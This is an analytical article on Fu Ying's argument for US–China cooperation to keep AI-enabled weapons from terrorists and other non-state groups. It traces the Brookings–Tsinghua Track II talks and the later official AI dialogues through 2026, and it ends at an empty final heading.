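# Fu Ying's proposal to keep AI weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups

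## Fu Ying and the unofficial US–China talks on military AI, 2019–2020

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued in 2019 and 2020 that the United States and China should cooperate on the risks of military artificial intelligence. Part of her argument was that both countries want to keep AI-enabled weapons, and the key technologies behind them, from terrorists and other non-state groups. An AI-enabled weapon uses AI to perform or support functions such as navigation, target recognition or the choice of target. At the time, Fu was leading the Chinese side in unofficial talks on military AI with American experts.

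### From the foreign ministry to Tsinghua

Fu is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She joined China's foreign ministry in 1978 and spent much of her career on Asian affairs. According to CISS's short biography, *Fu Ying*, she served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, then as a vice minister from 2009 to 2013. She then moved to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee and acted as spokesperson until 2018.

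Calling her retired is slightly too simple. *Fu Ying*, the Paris Peace Forum's speaker biography, lists her as vice-chair of the same congressional committee from 2018 to 2023, so she held a post in the legislature throughout the talks. But she had left the ministry, and nobody had to read her words as an offer from Beijing.

That let her speak more freely. If a serving vice minister tells an American counterpart that some class of target should be off limits for AI weapons, the Americans will record it as a Chinese position and hold the ministry to it later. If a former vice minister suggests the same thing and it is badly received at home, the government can truthfully say it never made the offer. She also knows from experience which ideas officials might accept.

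At the project's first public presentation, in December 2020, Fu devoted much of her keynote to China's official position, citing President Xi Jinping's message to the G20 and a data-security initiative from the foreign minister, Wang Yi (CISS, 2020). Her texts from this period mix her own suggestions with the government's line, and the two aren't always easy to tell apart.

### What a Track II dialogue can do

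Diplomats classify talks by who takes part and in what capacity. In Track I, officials meet on official business. In Track II, academics and other outside experts meet, and they may brief their governments afterwards but do not speak for them. In Track 1.5, serving officials join the experts but attend in a private capacity. Roberts (2020) sets out these distinctions in *Taking Stock*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory volume about fifteen years of Track 1.5 US–China talks on nuclear weapons.

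Unofficial talks appeal to governments because they carry very little risk. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks who had earlier worked in government, said in the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can look for where the two countries' policies might overlap, while the governments keep "total deniability" and use as much or as little of the result as they like. He added that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to do that work.

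A Track II meeting can't commit anyone, though. It can produce a definition, a draft rule or a clearer picture of how the other side thinks, but someone in government then has to want to use it. In the volume that Roberts edited, Lewis Dunn, a former US arms-control official, suggested that mixed talks explore the options first, and that official talks then add government approval and seek agreement on specific actions.

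The nuclear talks show that this handover can fail. A Pentagon agency paid about $5 million for 22 meetings between 2004 and 2019. It then withdrew, citing among its reasons the meetings' failure to bring about an official dialogue. Chinese participants thought this was the wrong test because they considered the meetings useful in themselves.

In *Topics for Track IIs*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, raised another risk of talks about technology. Experts who discuss dangerous AI systems in detail may spread knowledge of how to build them. That is awkward for any talks where proliferation is a concern, meaning the spread of weapons, or the means to make them, to those who lacked them.

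### The state of official contacts

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks began while the older nuclear talks were ending. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general of the People's Liberation Army who wrote the Chinese retrospective in the volume by Roberts, said that the United States and China had official, unofficial and mixed dialogues on almost every issue between them until the end of 2017. After that, according to Yao, almost all the dialogues between the two governments and their agencies halted. The Chinese side postponed the 2018 nuclear meeting in Beijing, citing new American sanctions on a department of the Chinese military. The Americans formally ended the nuclear talks in March 2020. Meanwhile, Chinese experts were finding it harder to get US visas, and several were harassed at American airports.

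Nobody disputed that the channels had closed. Yao, like other Chinese participants, put much of the blame on the Trump administration. The Americans pointed to dwindling Chinese participation and to Beijing's refusal to hold official nuclear talks.

The two governments had even less dialogue on AI to lose. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general and then president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, led the American side of the talks with Fu. In one of the paired essays in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), he wrote that the governments had no "sustained" dialogue on AI and national security, and that direct communication had also broken down across a range of other issues. His wording does not rule out occasional contact. AI had also come up in the nuclear talks, as one of several emerging technologies.

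Fu and Allen ran one of at least two unofficial channels. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on other Track II talks, which Jack Shanahan joined around 2020, just after leaving the US Defense Department. The participants were already working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

### Beijing, Munich and online

The talks grew out of a session on AI and its governance that Fu moderated on 9 July 2019 at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, which CISS had organised. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, described what followed at a public Brookings Institution webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). People from Brookings approached Fu after the session and asked whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security, which they did three months later.

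Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, gave the American reasons at the same webinar. Talk of an AI arms race was common in both capitals, trust was very low, and neither side had much chance to hear the other explain its intentions. In an arms race, each country builds because its rival is building, and the two can end up in a conflict that neither wanted. In his view, rules on nuclear non-proliferation had started between two superpowers and spread outwards, so a bilateral start looked more promising than a global one.

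The first session took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019, with the experts divided into groups by topic. Each side circulated memos before the early rounds, and Meserole thought the most useful were those on how AI systems fail. If planners in either country believe that the other side doesn't understand how unreliable these systems are, they have a reason to rush their own into service and skimp on safeguards. A memo from the other side that describes the failures correctly gives them less reason to do so.

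The groups worked between meetings and exchanged their results before the second session, held in Munich on 14 February 2020 during the Munich Security Conference. Huang (2020) reported for CISS in *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* that some of the Chinese scholars joined by video. The third session took place online because of the pandemic, on 26 and 27 October 2020 Beijing time. (A later CISS page gives the date as 31 October, but that can't be right because the centre had published its report of the meeting on the 30th.) The series has continued, and CISS counted 14 rounds by June 2026.

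Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua with long experience of arms control, led the Chinese team under Fu. He had once directed the arms control division of a Chinese physics institute. The list that Huang published after Munich has six other names. Two were researchers at CISS, one came from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, and one ran a laboratory on human–computer interaction at a Beijing university. The other two were engineers at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned company that supplies the Chinese military. The team members spoke in an unofficial capacity, but this does not mean they were independent of the state.

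Less is on record about the Americans. Besides Allen, the project members CISS named in December 2020 were Meserole and Tom Stefanick of Brookings, and Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute. The project's two funders were the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest.

The participants agreed to keep their discussions and findings confidential. Meserole said that privacy took the pressure off and helped to build trust. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, Brookings Institution staff wrote that they also hoped quiet work would help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. The secrecy was never complete, since CISS put short reports of the Munich and online sessions, including their topics, on its website within days. The confidentiality ended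 on 17 December 2020, when *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, published the essays by Fu and Allen. The public presentation at Tsinghua followed a day later.

### Four questions and what the teams agreed

Allen set out the agenda in his half of the piece he wrote with Fu. The first item, off-limits targets, covered whether AI-enabled weapons need new restrictions on what they may attack and whether some areas should be free of them altogether. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu later gave nuclear power plants and large dams as examples of the targets under discussion.

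The next topics were proportionality and human oversight. Proportionality has two meanings in international law, and the Chinese team drew on both. A state defending itself must keep its response in scale with the attack, and the expected harm to civilians from any single strike must not be excessive relative to the military gain. The teams asked how countries could apply these rules to machines and keep humans supervising them, so that a clash does not escalate by accident.

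The third item, off-limits data, covered two problems. One was whether to limit the kinds of data used to train weapons. The other was sabotage of that data. A machine-learning system learns to recognize military targets from examples, so an enemy who tampers with the examples could cause it to mistake a hospital for a barracks. Allen asked whether countries should agree not to sabotage one another's training data. The last item, norm-building, concerned the part the two countries should play in writing international rules.

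According to Allen, the two teams affirmed three points on these questions. First, the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, above all with proportionality and distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones. The weapons' developers and operators should be trained in that law and accountable for complying with it. Second, the weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Third, the talks should continue. The teams also wanted more testing, and more research into AI whose decisions people can explain, because current systems often fail in unexpected ways.

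The centre's report on the October session, CISS (2020), goes further than Allen's account in places. It records general agreement that the two countries should build a mechanism for managing AI-related crises, a point Allen left off his list. It also records the participants as agreeing that humans should "always" supervise a machine's autonomous decisions, where Allen wrote only of "appropriate" oversight, which leaves each military to decide how much supervision is enough. The Chinese team suggested a more exact approach, a five-step scale from semi-automated to fully automated weapons, but Fu's essay presents this as a Chinese proposal, not a joint one. Allen added that the shared views belonged to the experts and not necessarily to their governments.

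### Where non-state groups came in

The four agenda items covered what states should aim their own AI weapons at, how to supervise them, what data to train them on, and which rules to write. None was about terrorists or hackers. Keeping others from getting such weapons, called denial, is a separate task that raises its own questions, such as which parts and software to control and what to do about technology that is already public. The fourth item was broad enough to include these questions, but the published accounts don't indicate that the teams worked through them.

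Huang's report on Munich does not mention keeping AI weapons from non-state groups, and the agreed points it lists concern human supervision and international rules in general. The subject appears among the shared concerns eight months later, in October 2020, when CISS reported broad agreement that the two countries should push for international rules against several risks. Its examples were misjudgments caused by skewed data, "illegal proliferation of AI technologies" and the abuse of AI-empowered weapons.

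CISS did not specify whether the experts meant proliferation to other states, to private groups, or to both, or which law would make it illegal. Allen was more specific in December, when he listed the exploitation of AI weapons by non-state actors among the concerns both teams shared, and Fu wrote of hackers.

Other accounts from that month give the matter little space. Sarah Zheng covered the Tsinghua presentation for the *South China Morning Post*, and the topics in her article, *China-US relations*, are targets, data, legal rules and human oversight. *Noema*'s editor, Nathan Gardels, mentioned proliferation to non-state actors in his introduction to the two essays, *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, as "a further concern" after the questions about targets, data and escalation.

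## What Fu Ying proposed and how she argued for it

Fu came close to proposing joint action to keep AI weapons from non-state groups, but she never did so explicitly. In her *Noema* essay of December 2020, she warned that AI could reach hackers and urged the Chinese and US governments to start official talks. She did not write there that both countries want to keep AI-enabled weapons and their key technologies from terrorists, and that statement does not appear in the published accounts of her speeches in Beijing and Munich either. It is an interpretation of her argument that draws mostly on her own writing and partly on Allen, and its conclusion is an inference.

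### Her speeches and essays in order

Fu was writing about military AI before the talks began. A Chinese journal published her essay on AI and international relations in April 2019, and a paper of hers on the same subject became the first in CISS's series of reports. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), quoted both. (The centre's English listing of what is almost certainly the same report, CISS's *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), names no author, but the association credits it to Fu.)

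The association quoted Fu on competition between states, but quoted nothing from her about terrorists or hackers. She expected a country with a clear lead in AI to quickly turn it into an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield. She also thought that nobody yet knew how, or how much, AI would change war. Governments that responded without fully understanding these changes might build "a new Maginot line", a reference to the costly French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

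On 21 November 2019, a month after the first session with Brookings, Fu spoke on a panel at the New Economy Forum in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. An edited English version of her remarks appeared that December in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (Fu, 2019). She also reworked what appear to be the same remarks into an opinion piece, *Why the US Should Join China in Future-Proofing AI Technology*. CISS posted the Chinese text the following April as *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* ("Fu Ying's remarks on AI at the New Economy Forum") (2020).

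She did not mention weapons or terrorists there. She warned instead that the two countries might use technology to weaken or hurt each other. She recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union went through several crises before they accepted some restraint, and asked whether the world needed bigger ones to find the right path this time. Her case for cooperation was mostly economic. American companies led in semiconductors, China had the largest market of users, and researchers from the two countries had written more than 4,000 AI papers together between 2013 and 2017. She argued that neither country could monopolise the technology and that both would lose if they stopped working together.

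Fu appeared with Schmidt again at a public discussion in Munich on 15 February 2020, a day after the second session of the talks. According to CISS's *China And US Should Join Hands In AI Governance* (2020), she talked about jobs, privacy and how hard it is to make laws for a technology that changes so fast. Allen, commenting on their exchange, was the one who raised military uses.

Fu first raised proliferation in an essay published in *Noema* on 17 December 2020. She wrote that AI technology is "prone to proliferation" and warned that hackers might obtain it and "endanger public security". The warning takes up one sentence in a paragraph arguing that public education should teach the need for military restraint. She did not go on to propose export controls, shared intelligence or any other way of stopping the hackers. "Public security" is also the ordinary Chinese term for policing, so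 she may have been thinking of crime at home as much as attacks across borders.

Allen's half of the piece is more explicit. Among the concerns on which the teams agreed, he listed the growing proliferation of AI-enabled weapons and "the potential for non-state actors to exploit such systems". He was writing about weapons, where Fu had written about AI technology in general, and "non-state actors" covers far more than hackers. But Allen did not say whether by "exploit" he meant that a militia might buy or build its own AI-guided drone, or that it might break into an army's. He wrote a few words later that civilians could die if "malicious actors" exploited the weapons, which fits either case. A government deals with the first danger by controlling who can get the technology, and with the second by securing its own equipment. Allen left the subject out of the three points that the teams formally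 affirmed.

The next day, Fu gave the keynote at Tsinghua. CISS's published summary of the speech does not mention terrorists. Zheng quoted her as saying that "we need to find an appropriate governance path", given that people now regarded the weaponisation of AI as inevitable.

A year later, Fu's centre published a clearer statement about terrorists, written by someone else. In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a CISS report on military AI and what China and the United States could do about it, Zhu (2021) noted that policy researchers worried terrorist organisations would use AI for reprisals. Zhu's examples were Islamic State's drone attacks in northern Iraq in 2016 and the attack on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in August 2018. Both show that non-state groups can obtain drones, but Zhu did not claim that AI had guided either attack.

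Zhu, a CISS researcher who drew on five rounds of the talks, then recommended three kinds of US–China cooperation: restraint in developing and using AI weapons, official talks on military AI, and more academic exchange, which might produce a shared glossary of AI terms. Zhu did not propose keeping the technology from terrorists, despite having named that danger explicitly.

### The argument, step by step

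If we put Fu's statements in order and fill the gaps, the case for joint action runs like this:

1. A total ban on AI weapons is out of reach. Fu says so. She expected that countries would struggle to agree on one and that any negotiations would drag on.
2. Armies will adopt AI anyway. Fu says this too. Judging from the pace of development, she called militarisation "all but inevitable".
3. States should therefore look for rules they can accept and work together to prevent the worst risks. This is the main recommendation of her essay.
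4. AI technology spreads easily, and some of it will reach people who misuse it. Fu says this about hackers.
5. Both China and the United States are exposed to that misuse. Fu only implies this. She wrote that many countries share the security concerns about AI, but she did not apply the point to attacks by private groups. Allen's list of shared concerns fills the gap.
6. Both countries would therefore gain from keeping AI weapons and their key technologies away from such groups, and they could cooperate on this while competing on much else. Fu does not draw this conclusion in the essay. It is an inference from the rest.

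The inference is natural. A ban would require each army to give up weapons that it expects its rival to build, whereas keeping AI weapons from non-state groups would leave both arsenals alone and restrict only groups that neither government wants armed. Fu's pessimism about militarisation also makes the case more urgent, because if many states build AI weapons, there will be more designs to steal and more equipment to go missing.

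Fu did not explain in 2020 why AI should spread more easily than other military technology. She came closer to giving a reason years later in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, which discusses a book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. By her account, they worried that people can write and run AI programs on any networked computer, whereas factories for ordinary weapons leave traces. That would explain why she used hackers as her example. The concern applies less to a complete weapon, which also needs an airframe, sensors and explosives.

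The argument is weakest where it moves from shared exposure to shared interest. Two countries can both be vulnerable to hackers and still disagree about a particular group, because one of them suffers most of the attacks or finds the group useful. Fu doesn't answer this objection in her essay, though she wasn't defending the conclusion it challenges.

Fu's case for cooperation is also in some tension with her aim of keeping AI weapons from terrorists. At the New Economy Forum, she praised how AI researchers across the world share ideas and build on one another's work, and she warned the United States against cutting its technology industry off from China's. But that kind of openness is a large part of why the technology spreads. A serious effort to keep it from terrorists would mean restricting some of the exchange she wanted to protect, and she did not say which parts she would restrict.

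### Her other proposals

Fu gave much more space to what states should do with their own weapons. She started from existing international law. The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and proportionality limits what it may do in self-defence. Fu doubted that AI weapons could judge which attacks are necessary or proportionate, so she wanted human commanders to keep the initiative.

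She did call for one outright prohibition, on decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Her meaning is unclear. Earlier in the essay she had listed responsibility among the human qualities that AI cannot accurately reflect, so read literally, the prohibition would cover every such system. She presumably meant systems that leave no human answerable for the decision.

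The Chinese team's scale of autonomy was meant to make human control more precise. Between semi-automated and fully automated, its levels are partially, conditionally and highly automated, terms similar to those engineers use for self-driving cars. Fu hoped a clear scale would help countries decide what people must still do at each level. The scale could also have helped keep AI weapons from non-state groups, since governments might have agreed to guard the most autonomous weapons most closely, but Fu did not suggest this.

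Under her rules, armies should collect training data lawfully and in sufficient quantity, label it accurately, and watch for tampering. At the Tsinghua event, Chinese experts added a "traffic light" rule for data collection, which would bar AI weapons from attacking civilian targets and limit them to fully identified military targets.

All of these rules depend on an army having lawyers, commanders and a government that other governments can hold to account. A terrorist group that gets hold of an autonomous drone will not check its plans against the UN Charter or classify the drone by its level of autonomy. Fu's rules might still reduce the danger indirectly, because an army that keeps close control over its weapons is less likely to lose them, but the rules do not replace measures to keep such weapons from terrorists.

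Action against non-state groups would fit more easily into her two proposals for how to negotiate, though she did not include it. In *Noema* she asked the two governments to begin official discussions on international norms and to look for areas of cooperation "based on their respective interests and concerns". She also asked them to translate and exchange their policy documents.

Fu's other idea, from the Tsinghua keynote, was a select committee of researchers, officials and policy specialists on the international governance of AI. She modelled it on the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957 and helped prepare the ground for nuclear arms control. Such a committee could have worked out which AI capabilities would be most dangerous in a terrorist's hands, which diplomats would struggle to do alone.

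Fu argued for acting early by pointing to nuclear weapons and cybersecurity. In the keynote, she said that agreement on governing nuclear weapons came too late, after they had put all of humanity in danger, and that cybersecurity had no rules in its early years. She hoped that this time the rules would stay ahead of the technology. Allen also made the comparison with cybersecurity in *Noema*. He wrote that serious debate about cybersecurity started only after the world had built its networks and attackers had begun to exploit them, whereas most AI weapons were still immature and few armies had deployed them.

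In Munich ten months earlier, Fu had been more cautious about early rules, warning that they could hold a technology back. She was talking about civilian AI, and it is reasonable to want weapons regulated sooner than medical software. However, much of the technology is dual-use, meaning that the same chips and programs serve civilian and military purposes, so early rules for one use often affect the other.

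Although Fu did not say so, the historical lesson applies even more strongly to keeping AI weapons from non-state groups than to setting rules for armies, because governments can't easily take back a program that thousands of people have already copied. They can still agree to restrain their armies after a weapon is in service, as the Americans and Soviets eventually did.

### What she left open

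Fu never said which technologies the two countries should guard. In her 2019 work she described current AI as a product of computing power, algorithms and data, which would need different controls. Officials can stop advanced chips at a border, but algorithms appear in published papers, and anyone who has a dataset can copy it. Chips would be the obvious place to start, but Fu had pointed out that American companies led in semiconductors, so Washington would hold most of the controls. Beijing would want to know how a restriction aimed at terrorists differed from one aimed at China.

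Her only example of a dangerous group was hackers, a word that covers teenagers, criminal gangs and contractors working for a government. Allen's term, "non-state actors", is even broader. Her centre, CISS, was more specific in 2026. Its report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), named terrorist organisations and transnational criminal groups.

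She also left out that such groups get some of their weapons from states. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, which Brookings published while its talks with Fu's centre were under way, Kania (2020) argued that Chinese arms sales were speeding the spread of these capabilities to non-state actors. If that is right, part of the remedy lies in Beijing's own export policy. Fu described the technology as drifting into the hands of hackers, as if governments had no part in spreading it. An American negotiator would surely have raised Kania's point.

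Fu wrote that no one or two countries could solve these problems alone, and she endorsed the Chinese government's preference for agreements open to all states. A list of forbidden technologies drawn up by the United States and China would not fit that principle well. Her select committee could have advised on such a list, but she gave it no power to enforce one.

She did not say how either country would check that the other was complying. Her colleagues knew this problem well. In 2019 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which had a member on her team, had quoted the British scholar Kenneth Payne on the "persistent problems in defining technologies and monitoring compliance" that hinder AI arms control. The association itself thought an agreement to control algorithms was unlikely while relations between the major powers were so poor.

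## How the idea was received and taken up, 2020–2026

The early response to Fu's proposals focused on what the two armies might do to each other. The headline of Zheng's December 2020 report was about preventing an AI arms race, and she opened with the rivalry between the two countries and the need for international norms. She quoted Allen's view that nations "need not revert to the kind of brinkmanship" that drove the Cold War nuclear build-up.

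Zhu's report for CISS a year later helps to explain this emphasis. According to Zhu, senior military and diplomatic figures in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had shown, some more openly than others, that they feared an unintended war between China and the United States. Much of the report is about how such a war might start, for example if machines left commanders too little time to think or one side misread the other's intentions. Zhu mentions terrorists briefly when discussing the spread of technology, near an estimate that at least 90 countries and non-state groups already owned unarmed drones. If so, it was too late to keep the aircraft from many of these groups, and states could deny them only the weapons and the targeting software.

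### China's official texts

In December 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper on military AI to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asked countries to keep AI weapons under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also asked them to "mitigate the proliferation risks of military applications of AI" and to "prevent misuse and malicious use of relevant weapon systems".

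Either phrase could cover terrorists, but the ministry didn't name them. The line about misuse comes in a passage on the laws of war and civilian casualties, so it probably refers to armies. Beijing ended the paper by objecting to governments that define national security too broadly and put up barriers in science and technology. That looks like a complaint about American export controls, and it would also complicate any plan to restrict military AI to stop terrorists.

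In The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), the reviewer dismissed the paper as "gibberish". The reviewer thought the first thing to look for in such a document was whether the government meant to build lethal autonomous weapons itself, not how it would keep them from terrorists.

China came closest to Fu's idea in October 2023, when it published its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a statement of principles for AI in general. In the English version from the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney, China called on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". China thus named the groups and asked for joint action, which Fu had not done in 2020.

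But the sentence covers all AI technologies, including voice cloning used by a gang for fraud as well as a militia's self-guiding drone. Beijing addressed it to all countries, without singling out the United States, and attached no measures to it. In the next sentence, Beijing asked governments, especially those of major countries, to be prudent with military AI, but it did not link the two points. Elsewhere in the Chinese text, it encouraged countries to share AI knowledge and open-source the technology, and opposed blocking other countries' AI supply chains. The government's policy therefore contains the same tension as Fu's position, between open exchange and keeping the technology from dangerous people.

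China returned to military AI in April 2025, in a submission requested by the UN General Assembly. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) advised countries to "reduce proliferation risks" without hindering innovation or peaceful uses. In summarising China's earlier proposals, the ministry repeated the 2023 Initiative's request for prudence in military AI. It left out the neighbouring sentence about terrorists, although the summary would have been an obvious place to specify whose access to the technology worried it.

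In these three texts, Beijing warned about the proliferation of AI weapons without naming terrorists, and named terrorists only when writing about AI in general. None of the texts links terrorists to AI weapons or proposes a joint effort with Washington.

### Government talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Published accounts differ on the agenda. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, listed technological risks, global governance and other shared concerns in his centre's collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote that the meeting focused on military applications. They thought it went badly because the US sent technical experts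 while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their parallel statement was not a treaty and covered only what states do with their own arsenals. President Donald Trump met Xi in Busan in 2025. According to Sun, both sides said afterwards that they would continue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI, but this committed them to very little.

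Non-state groups became a prominent subject in spring 2026. The immediate cause was Claude Mythos, a new model from the American AI company Anthropic. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for reviving the government talks. Hass and Chan reported in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that, before Trump's visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May, US Treasury officials indicated that he and Xi would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors".

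After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". An American cabinet member was now stating the goal of denying these groups access, which Fu had only hinted at. He was talking about general-purpose AI models, though, not weapons. His statement still fits well with the part of Fu's 2020 essay that warned about hackers, who have more use for a model that finds flaws in software than for an autonomous drone.

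Fu had wanted many countries to write norms together, but Bessent wanted a less equal kind of cooperation. In May, The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported his opinion that the talks would not be happening if China were ahead in AI. He planned to put in place "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then spread them to the rest of the world. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he did not confirm Bessent's protocol.

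Outside experts disagreed over how much to attempt. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thought the governments could define red lines on several subjects, including the use of AI by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander considered this too ambitious. They wanted government specialists to compare how they test models and reduce dangers such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, without negotiating. They also wanted export controls left out of the talks.

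The dialogue did take place, but as part of the trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two teams had discussed AI during their economic consultations. Three days later, China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This arrangement fit naturally with Bessent's role in handling trade negotiations with China, but trade officials are an odd choice if the aim is to keep weapons from terrorists.

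Xi visited Washington later that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's summary of the results: the governments would hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and open a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same terms but used the name "AI". Both accounts included plans for another round in November. Neither mentions non-state actors, who had been the main focus of Bessent's protocol in May.

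On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as Reuters reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing could help keep AI weapons from non-state groups, because a developer that finds its model can plan a cyberattack could add safeguards before criminals get access. The incident channel could also help if one government used it to warn the other that a terrorist group had misused a model. But a week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

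EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any major military action that uses AI. The agreement goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is close to what Fu had asked of commanders in 2020, but it does not limit what terrorist groups can obtain.

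In the same interview, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. In May he had presented AI misuse as a problem for the two governments to solve together, but he now presented Chinese models as part of that problem. It is unclear from the reports from Shenzhen whether the separate round of talks promised for November took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

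### The later unofficial talks

The Brookings–Tsinghua group kept meeting throughout and had held 11 rounds by January 2025, when Colin Kahl described its work at the Brookings Institution webinar. Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, led the American team by then. The teams had found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024. In its Chinese portion, Tsinghua University's CISS defined intelligent weapons as weapons and other military equipment fitted with advanced technologies such as AI. Two governments trying to keep such weapons from terrorists need to agree on what counts as one, but this definition is so broad that it would cover a great deal of ordinary military hardware.

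Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said at the webinar that everyone agreed on managing AI's risks, but the experts repeatedly had to ask which risks they meant. Some of the risks they discussed were old cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse. Xiao Qian listed the main tasks of the first five years as identifying risks, looking for consensus on military rules and writing the glossary. She thought the talks had built trust among the experts but that tension between the two countries had limited their progress. Xu (2025) quoted her in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* as saying that think tanks should carry on even if governments were not ready to discuss the subject directly.

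In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun listed AI's potential to "enable" terrorist organisations under non-military cooperation, as one of the dangers that no country can handle alone. On military matters, he advised the governments to build on principles they already shared and not to rush into substantive talks, because nuclear and other strategic weapons were too sensitive and trust was too low. This separation is practical because officials can discuss how criminals misuse a commercial model without revealing anything about their own arsenals, while a discussion of which weapons terrorists might steal would soon touch on military secrets.

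### Fu's turn towards AI safety

By February 2025, Fu had moved on to broader questions. That month, after a side event at the AI summit in Paris, she published *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, which did not propose any controls on weapons. She described two levels of concern in China, the first about the safety of AI in everyday uses such as finance and health care, and the second about future risk and how countries might cooperate on it. She added geopolitical interference as a third, and blamed the United States for trying to block China's technological progress.

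Fu discussed dangerous users only in reply to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher on the same panel, who had warned that bad actors could misuse open-source AI. Much of what is called open-source AI consists of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Fu accepted that openness carries risks, but argued that it also lets people find and repair safety flaws sooner. She said that the secrecy of some large companies' models worried her more. Bengio agreed that openness helps people find flaws. Fu was now defending one of the main ways AI spreads, though in 2020 she had treated its spread to hackers as a danger in itself. The two positions are compatible if the benefit of faster repairs outweighs the harm from misuse, but she offered no evidence of the size of either.

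Fu returned to AI weapons in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, which she completed no earlier than September 2025. She described the project with Brookings as an encouraging example of academic cooperation and singled out its work on humanitarian law and civilian targets. Most of the essay is about AI's effect on human thought and China's record in governing the technology. She mentioned that Chinese rules aim to prevent the abuse of AI in the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields, which is relevant to terrorism, but she presented this as a domestic achievement, not as a subject for talks with Washington. She also complained that the US administration showed little willingness to discuss AI governance with China.

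### Evidence of influence

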